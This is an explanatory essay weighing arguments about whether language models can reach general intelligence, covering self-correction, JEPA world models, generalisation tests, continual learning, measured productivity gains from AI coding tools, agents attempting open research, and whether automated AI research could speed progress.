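Asking a model to check its own work doesn't reliably correct its errors. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with each round of checking. If a model keeps a right answer with probability c and fixes a wrong one with probability f, then a chance P becomes cP + f(1 − P). With c at 95% and f at 20%, repeated checking moves the chance towards 80%, whether it starts higher or lower. A question that the model first gets right 60% of the time improves to 65% after one round, but one that it gets right 90% of the time falls to 87.5%, because the model changes more right answers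 to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds the hypothesis that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. Both papers concern checking without outside feedback, such as the results of software tests or a proof checker, which can show the model that something is wrong.

Repeating each step and taking a vote can also remove errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a fresh call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a lead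 of three votes leaves roughly one error in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system completed over a million steps without an error, using fairly small models. But its designers had already divided the task into steps with one correct answer each, which nobody can do for a research project.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results fitted well with a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human. He dropped this model in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. The analysis suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds, and that people's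 success rates fall less than AI agents' on very long tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a constant 0.1%. The combined failure rate still falls, from 0.45% a step over the first 100 steps to 0.18% over the next 400, only because most of the harder runs have already failed. Zhao uses repeated attempts at the same task to separate this effect from a real change in risk during a task. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models suggest that risk rises during a task, but they rely on assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times.

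LeCun argued that scale could never fix error accumulation, and that claim has failed. If each token had a 1% chance of error, a 10,000-token answer would have no realistic chance of being right, yet reasoning models often write more than that before they reach a correct answer. Agents still fail at long, loosely defined tasks, and scaling hasn't fixed this yet. Current methods such as reasoning, outside checks and voting have all helped, though voting multiplies the compute required.

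### Whether text can teach a model about the world

Another argument is that language models handle words without knowing what the words are about. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors called them "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of language according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, a model trained only on text can learn only how words relate to other words.

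Experiments on models' internal workings have weakened that conclusion. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. When they altered this encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network was using the encoding to make its predictions. Researchers at Anthropic later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans text before writing it.

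This is good evidence against the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a model of what produces them. It is much weaker evidence that language models understand the everyday world. An Othello board has 64 squares and the record of moves is complete, whereas people rarely write down what everyone can see. Models have also used accidental patterns in the wording of language tests as shortcuts. A network could learn an accurate model of one subject and only surface patterns for another.

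The causal version of the argument is harder to answer. Someone who only watches a city can learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but not that banning umbrellas would leave the streets just as wet. Learning that requires an intervention, and a model in pre-training never intervenes. But much of its training text describes other people's interventions, such as laboratory experiments and fixes to faulty programs. A model trained with reinforcement learning also intervenes when it edits a program and runs the tests. The argument is convincing for a system that only observes, but companies no longer train their best models by observation alone.

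LeCun made a more practical claim in his 2024 lecture, that language models are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. He also pointed out that they perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. This is true for each token, and it explains why the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment failed so early when they had to answer immediately. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit, because a model can use more tokens on a harder problem. Language models have since become good at mathematics and using tools. LeCun may still be right about physical common sense, which mathematics scores don't measure.

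### How JEPA works and what it has achieved

LeCun bases his alternative on the fact that much of the world is unpredictable in detail. A system that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of its input, so it can ignore the leaves while tracking a car in the same scene.

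Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest published test of the idea, carried out at Meta with LeCun among the authors. Training begins by cutting a video into small patches and hiding some of them. A network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, uses these to guess the representations of the hidden patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, which sees the whole video, supplies the right answers. Training then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference:

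minimise ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches.

The encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every video the same representation, but the representations would then be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never adjusting the slow copy directly to make the prediction easier. Other versions add a term to the formula that favors representations that carry more information.

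At this stage the system has learned only from observation. Assran and colleagues next froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video paired with data on the arm's movements, so that it learned the effect of each movement. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of different movements and chooses those that would bring it closest to the goal. After acting, it observes the result and plans again.

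The encoder was trained on more than a million hours of video and 1 million images. With a small classifier added, it classified the action correctly in 77.3% of clips on a test of motion understanding. It improved on the previous best result for predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next by 44%. Robot arms in two laboratories used the system to pick up and place objects, although it had no training data from either one. These results are impressive given how little robot data the system used, but picking up and placing objects falls far short of general intelligence.

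*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a whole JEPA system directly from pixels and compares it with earlier versions on navigation and object handling, and *LeWAM* (2026) uses one model both to predict the world and to choose actions. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites growing evidence that predicting representations helps a system plan physical actions more than reconstructing pixels does. It also notes that a version of JEPA that can represent uncertainty about the future has worked only in theory and toy experiments. None of this work shows JEPA writing a program, proving a theorem or doing office work, so it can't yet show that language models are the wrong basis for AGI.

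V-JEPA 2 also has more in common with language models than the public argument suggests. Its encoder and predictor are transformers. Scaling up its video data, model size, training time and resolution together raised its average accuracy by 4 points, to 88.2%. The version that controls robots predicts one step after another, so its errors can accumulate too. To deal with this, it observes its surroundings again after each action, much as a programming agent runs tests. The causal objection also applies, because the system learned what movements do only from data that included them.

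Scaling text therefore hasn't closed the gap in physical understanding, and perhaps can't do so efficiently. Training on video with a new objective would count as a new method under a strict definition. But V-JEPA 2 performed best on questions about video after Assran and colleagues had connected it to a language model, which suggests that video models and language models could be combined in one system.

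### Whether models can solve new kinds of problem

Marcus claims that neural networks fail on material unlike their training data. This claim is hard to test on leading models because their makers don't publish that data, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a problem differs from it.

Chollet has offered a precise account of what language models might lack. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by training a system on enough data. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same score at a game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 2 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

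Scaling then seems to add only skill, unless larger models also become quicker to learn things that were not in their training. Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests to measure that kind of learning. In its best run on the newest test, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did. The model learned quickly if only its moves in the game count as experience, but if the trillions of tokens it read in pre-training count too, it has had vastly more practice than any person. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge into account, so he can accept the score and still deny that the model is very intelligent. An employer has less reason to care how much pre-training the model needed, because the developer has already paid for it.

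One objection to the early successes on these puzzles was that they cost too much. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would solve one of the tasks given to a preview version of o3 for less than $5, and that his ten-year-old child could do it. On this view, scaling closes the gap, but too expensively. That is a serious problem for a product but weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the cost of a fixed level of performance has been falling quickly.

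Altered tests give the critics more direct evidence. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers, rewrote school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark, with accuracy falling by up to about 65%. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. A pupil who understood the problem would ignore the size of the fruit, so these models had evidently learned part of the method as a pattern in the wording.

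The drop in accuracy varied widely, though, and OpenAI's first reasoning model lost much less than the weakest models. That pattern is more consistent with a weakness that training reduces than with a fixed limit. Models that solve open research problems are also unlikely to be relying on remembered school exercises, although they could still occasionally make simple mistakes like the one in the kiwi problem.

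A different Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, made the stronger claim in June 2025 that models' reasoning was partly an illusion. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase step by step. On the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues recount, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. The paper treated such collapses as evidence for its claim.

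Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes carrying it out. A small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve a six-disk puzzle 94% of the time, a ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and a twelve-disk puzzle 2% of the time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and divided the puzzle into smaller parts, suggests another reason for the collapse. The model wrote less when the puzzle grew too large, possibly because a full answer would not fit within its length limit. Critics of the original paper also found that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

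These replies undermine the argument that because models collapse on long puzzles, they will never be able to reason. A model with tools could avoid the problem by writing a short program that prints every move. But the replies don't show that the models were reasoning well. Somebody who understands the Towers of Hanoi should be able to notice a misplaced disk, and Sinha and colleagues agree that failing to execute a known plan is a real weakness.

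Together, the tests suggest that models generalise less reliably than people, but that the gap has narrowed. They don't support the claim that it can't close. The better objection, as of 2026, is that such tests favour problems with checkable answers.

### Learning after release

A language model can use a correction the user made earlier in a session, but once the session ends, it can draw only on what other software has saved. Karpathy, Sutskever and AAAI's panel all treat this as a central gap. An employee who is mediocre in the first week may be excellent after six months, whereas a model starts each new session with only the notes saved from earlier ones.

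Companies can't solve this simply by continuing to train a model after its release. When a network trains on new material, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A single model also serves millions of people, and training it on their conversations could expose one user's private information to others. A model that changes every day is also difficult to test for safety.

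Stored notes are the obvious substitute. In *Experience Scaling*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 turn its past interactions into short general lessons and retrieve the relevant ones for later questions. On school biology questions new to the model, the lessons raised accuracy by 4.6% over the plain model and 3% over a system that retrieved the raw records. However, as lessons accumulated they began to lower accuracy, so the system had to condense them regularly. The gains were small, and answering test questions is much easier than learning a profession.

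Lessons of this kind are a form of scaffolding, which is a current method, but a model that kept updating its own weights would be using a new one. The cases in between are harder to classify. Developers can already train a separate version of a model on one customer's documents, and leading companies release new models every few months, so a model's successor can learn from its mistakes even if the model itself can't. Neither practice provides learning that happens during the work and stays specific to the person or firm involved. Scaling has not provided it either, and it is hard to see how a larger pre-training run could, because the training data can't include facts about a client that arise next year. This is the strongest case of a gap that scale alone cannot close. Whether the gap blocks AGI depends on how far long contexts and good notes can substitute for this kind of learning.

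Language models also have difficulty learning from few examples. LeCun calculated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text used to train a language model. At the same rate, reading the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would take over 600,000 years. He also often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first.

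A common reply is that people don't start from nothing, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain. On this view, pre-training takes the place of both evolution and childhood. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store the contents of a library. Evolution must therefore have supplied mainly a good way of learning, which is what critics say language models lack.

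LeCun replies instead that children take in more data than language models. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text he assumed for a language model. This suggests that text is a narrow source, but it doesn't show that the amount of visual data explains the child's ability. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, though probably in much less detail, and it is still less capable overall than a four-year-old. Much of what reaches the eye is also repetitive, since one moment looks almost exactly like the next.

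*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes that the difference lies in how people train networks. It suggests training extremely large networks for relatively few steps on small, varied datasets, with unusually large changes to the weights at each step. Such a network would perform badly until late in training and then generalise much better. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right. If it is right, developers would need to change their training method but could keep the existing architecture, and they would still need a great deal of scale, so both camps could claim support from the result.

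The criticism that language models learn poorly from few examples is best read as a claim about how much data they need. Developers compensate by training on enormous amounts of data, which works where the data exist but fails where examples are few, as with a new disease or a firm's only merger. Larger models do learn from a handful of examples placed in their context, so scale supplies some of this ability, but nobody has shown that it will supply as much as people have.

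### Experience and the body

Sutton regards intelligence as learning to achieve goals, and objects that a model trained to predict what people write has no goal in the world. When it predicts the wrong next word, it learns something about writers, whereas an animal learns about branches themselves by misjudging one. He therefore thinks that a system should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, and keep doing so for as long as it operates.

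Reinforcement learning partly meets Sutton's objection, because a model trained this way to write programs has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Sutton can reply that people have to build the training environments and that the model stops learning when it is released. Both points are fair. The environments would cost less to build if models could help. The second point is the lack of continual learning discussed earlier.

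Researchers in embodied AI argue that a system also needs a body. This can mean that general intelligence includes physical work, which is true under the definition of HLMI but false under the cognitive definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. It can also mean that a mind needs a body to understand anything properly, even mathematics or law. Models without bodies have solved research problems, which is strong evidence against this second claim, at least for abstract subjects.

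Robots lag far behind people in physical skill. In his lecture, LeCun said that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, and that no robot could. The web contains trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel and do, so developers have to collect robot data themselves, which is slow and expensive. V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data, which suggests that video could supply most of the information a robot needs.

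Having a body and experience is not enough to make a system learn as efficiently as a person. Waymo's driving system isn't a language model, and it learns from real and simulated roads. An article in Transformer reports that the system has covered more than 200 million miles, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and still makes strange mistakes. Its author passed her driving test after about 50 hours of practice. Deep learning in general evidently needs too much practice, so replacing language models with another kind of neural network might not solve the problem.

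The critics also disagree about what AI needs instead. Sutton wants reinforcement learning at the centre of AI, while LeCun, in his slides, recommends abandoning it in favour of planning with a world model, and using it only when the plan's results differ from the prediction. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asked for systems that learn from the senses, remember, plan and reason, and are controllable by design. Marcus would add symbolic rules, and Chollet puts efficiency first. Their shared doubt about language models is informative because they reached it from different starting points. But they have not agreed on one missing ingredient, and the existing alternatives have yet to outperform language models on the kinds of work that most definitions of AGI cover.

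## How much AI-written code speeds up research so far

Even if language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, they could help researchers invent systems that have them. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI research. It is much harder to measure than the amount of code AI writes, because somebody still has to check the code, merge it into a project, run an experiment with it and work out what the results mean. The measured gains shrink over these steps. Developers who use the newest tools write many times as much code, but they submit only about one and a half to two and a half times as many finished changes and release about 30% more software. An independent test in 2026 found that AI agents could run the experiments but could not work out the answers to the research questions.

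### METR's trials with experienced programmers

METR ran the best-known test in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects they worked on. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, averaging two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They had to define each task before the flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

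The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This is a good reason to discount other estimates based on people's impressions.

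Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, which the AI couldn't use. Inexperience with Cursor probably wasn't the main cause, because programmers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

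With AI, the programmers also produced 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Anyone who measured their productivity in lines of code would have concluded that AI had sped them up.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result. They thought AI might help much more on new projects or when programmers don't know the code well, and that better models might soon speed up work even in this setting. The models in the trial are now well out of date.

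METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

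METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's decision to cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

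Self-reported gains are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI tools. Median estimates of how much the tools raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the tools had raised it 1.3 times in March 2025, when programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people and tasks, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the trial had been.

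### More code to merge and review

Larger gains appear where developers have used newer tools for longer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by adopting AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

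Part of this rise reflects changes that affected the whole company. To separate these from the effect of AI use, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase by April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with use.

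The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The simplest model puts the average gain at 42%, but two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted put it at about 14% and 18%. Neither of these lower estimates was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the two methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they attribute much of the rapid improvement in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

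Little of the gain seems to come from employees finding ways to raise the company's target number without doing more work. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the median pull request, but it grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

The age of the code also helps explain why this study's results differ from those of METR's first trial. In the company's projects created since 2022, AI raised output by about 44%. In older ones, the estimated gain was only 12%, which could have been due to chance. The projects in METR's trial were ten years old on average.

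The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company coped mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain because nobody fully understands it.

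He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

AI research code shows signs of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 public code repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, and the true share must be higher because many uses leave no trace. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them.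 Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific users may be responsible for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source software generally, most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

### From code to released software

Merged code is useful only if it ends up in something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same week would have been less reliable, because many who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

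The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, assistants that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

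The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity is measured in commits. For the same developers using the same tools, lines of code increased by more than 1,600% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort, such as review or design decisions. Suppose the earlier stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort as before. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

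[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means the extra material is a very poor substitute. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

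This ceiling exists only while the next stage needs people and the effort they put into it stays the same. A company can move engineers from writing code to reviewing it, or hand the reviewing to AI, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. The model therefore explains well why large gains in coding have produced small gains in software so far, but it is a poor basis for predicting that this will continue.

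The gains are smaller still when measured by how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

Releases are an imperfect stand-in for research results. Researchers often need a program for only one experiment, and it may not have to meet commercial standards. Review and packaging could therefore reduce the speedup less for research code than these figures suggest. But a researcher who writes experiments three times as fast still has to find the chips to run them and decide which are worth running.

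### What the AI companies report

The companies that build leading models report much larger gains, which outsiders mostly can't check. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

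The first figure is a share of code, which can't be converted into a speed. If Claude writes 80% of a program, the engineer might finish in a fifth of the time or take just as long, depending on how much work it takes to instruct Claude and correct its mistakes. The second figure measures the volume of code, which rose in METR's first trial even as the programmers slowed down. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. It also says that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

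Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports. This is half the increase in code, and it still depends on the staff's own impressions. If they overestimated their speed by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, they would really produce about 2.7 times as much. Their error could easily be smaller or larger, since they use much better models and know them well.

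Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to research itself. In one, a model tries to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Skilled people typically make it four times faster, while Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster, according to DrMBL's *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code*. This is an impressive result on a task that matters to AI companies, but the figure measures the program's speed rather than the researchers'. The task also has an exact measure of success, so the model can try many changes and keep whichever works best.

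The other test measures judgement. Anthropic gives the model a research session in progress and compares its proposed next step with the human researcher's choice. The best model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. If this holds up, it would be some of the most important evidence in the debate, because critics think models are bad at choosing the next step. But these percentages depend on who judges the proposals and how Anthropic selected the sessions. Choosing one good next step is also much easier than keeping a project on a sensible course for weeks.

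OpenAI has similarly advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper also points out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution.

Anthropic published its figures while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, so it had a reason to impress investors. The same post also argued for a way of pausing AI development, which is less obviously meant to attract them. Sarma and colleagues regard AI's acceleration of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains. They think AI companies are best placed to measure it, but expect competition to make individual companies reluctant to develop or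 share such measures. A randomised trial inside one of these companies would be better evidence than any of the current figures, although METR's experience suggests that few of the engineers would agree to work without AI.

### Whether agents can answer research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested directly whether an AI agent could carry out research and write it up. They gave the agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent had to answer each question and write its own paper without seeing the original. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables and spreadsheets have changed in character.

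The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for running experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2, meaning "reject", and the paper on tables a 1, meaning "strong reject".

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with very little human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how this part would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents started with hypotheses similar to those of the original authors, who found a few of the agents' minor results interesting. The agents also reported their failures honestly and dropped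 attractive claims that the data did not support.

The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with their results. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, without trying two of the three methods on its list. The agent working on tables tested a few ideas on small datasets, got poor results and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, even though their papers did not meet the standard they had been told to reach.

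The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This suggests that models can recognise poor research more easily than they can produce good research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

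Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can check the verdicts. They repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so the test is better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of what they can do now.

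AI-written papers have had some success with ordinary reviewers. One scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the company behind another says a leading language-technology conference accepted it, although people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and because reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again.

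Naam found that OpenAI's models have progressed more slowly on the company's own research tasks than forecasts implied, which fits with these failures. But a company can change the tasks it uses as its models improve, so his finding is better evidence of a gap between tests and research than of a halt in progress.

The importance of these failures depends on how much AI research requires open-ended judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Much of the work at an AI company is improving a number, such as the speed of a training run or a score on a test. Agents are already good at this, and have beaten expert results at optimising models about the size of GPT-2. A researcher can also hand over only part of a project. She can choose the question, let an agent build and run the experiments, and step in when it gives up too early. If she spends most of her week on engineering,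 the agent could save her a great deal of time even if Kirgis and colleagues' graders would reject it as an author.

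## Whether faster research could carry AI past a plateau

Language models could lead to AGI without becoming AGI themselves, by helping researchers invent the methods that today's models lack. The argument has several steps, any of which could fail. Models first automate coding, then running experiments, and finally choosing which ideas to test. This speeds up the discovery of new methods. Those methods overcome whatever holds current models back, which could be a shortage of chips or a missing ability such as learning on the job.

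Automation has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic says its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write entire files. Other research work is now being automated too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, however. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise long AGI timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

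Even a moderate speed-up in research could matter. If AGI needs an idea that people would otherwise take 20 years to find, tripling the speed of research would cut that to under seven. Faster research could also make up for a stall in spending. Effective compute in the largest training runs grows about 15-fold a year, but would grow only about 4.5-fold if spending on each new site stopped rising. To restore the 15-fold rate, algorithms would have to improve tenfold each year instead of threefold, which would require algorithmic progress to be about 2.1 times as fast.

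In a more ambitious version of the argument, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, until progress accelerates without additional people or chips. Most of the mathematical work concerns this version, but anyone who expects a lasting plateau has to answer the modest version too.

### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

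1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A 100-hour project would then take 64 hours, 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, so research would go about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 60 hours would remain, so research couldn't go more than 1.67 times as fast unless the rest of the work also sped up.

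| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes ten times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Extending AI from 40% of the work to 70% speeds up research far more than perfecting its coding does, so the later stages of automation matter a great deal. On present evidence, choosing ideas is the hardest stage to automate, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments but gave up on promising approaches too early.

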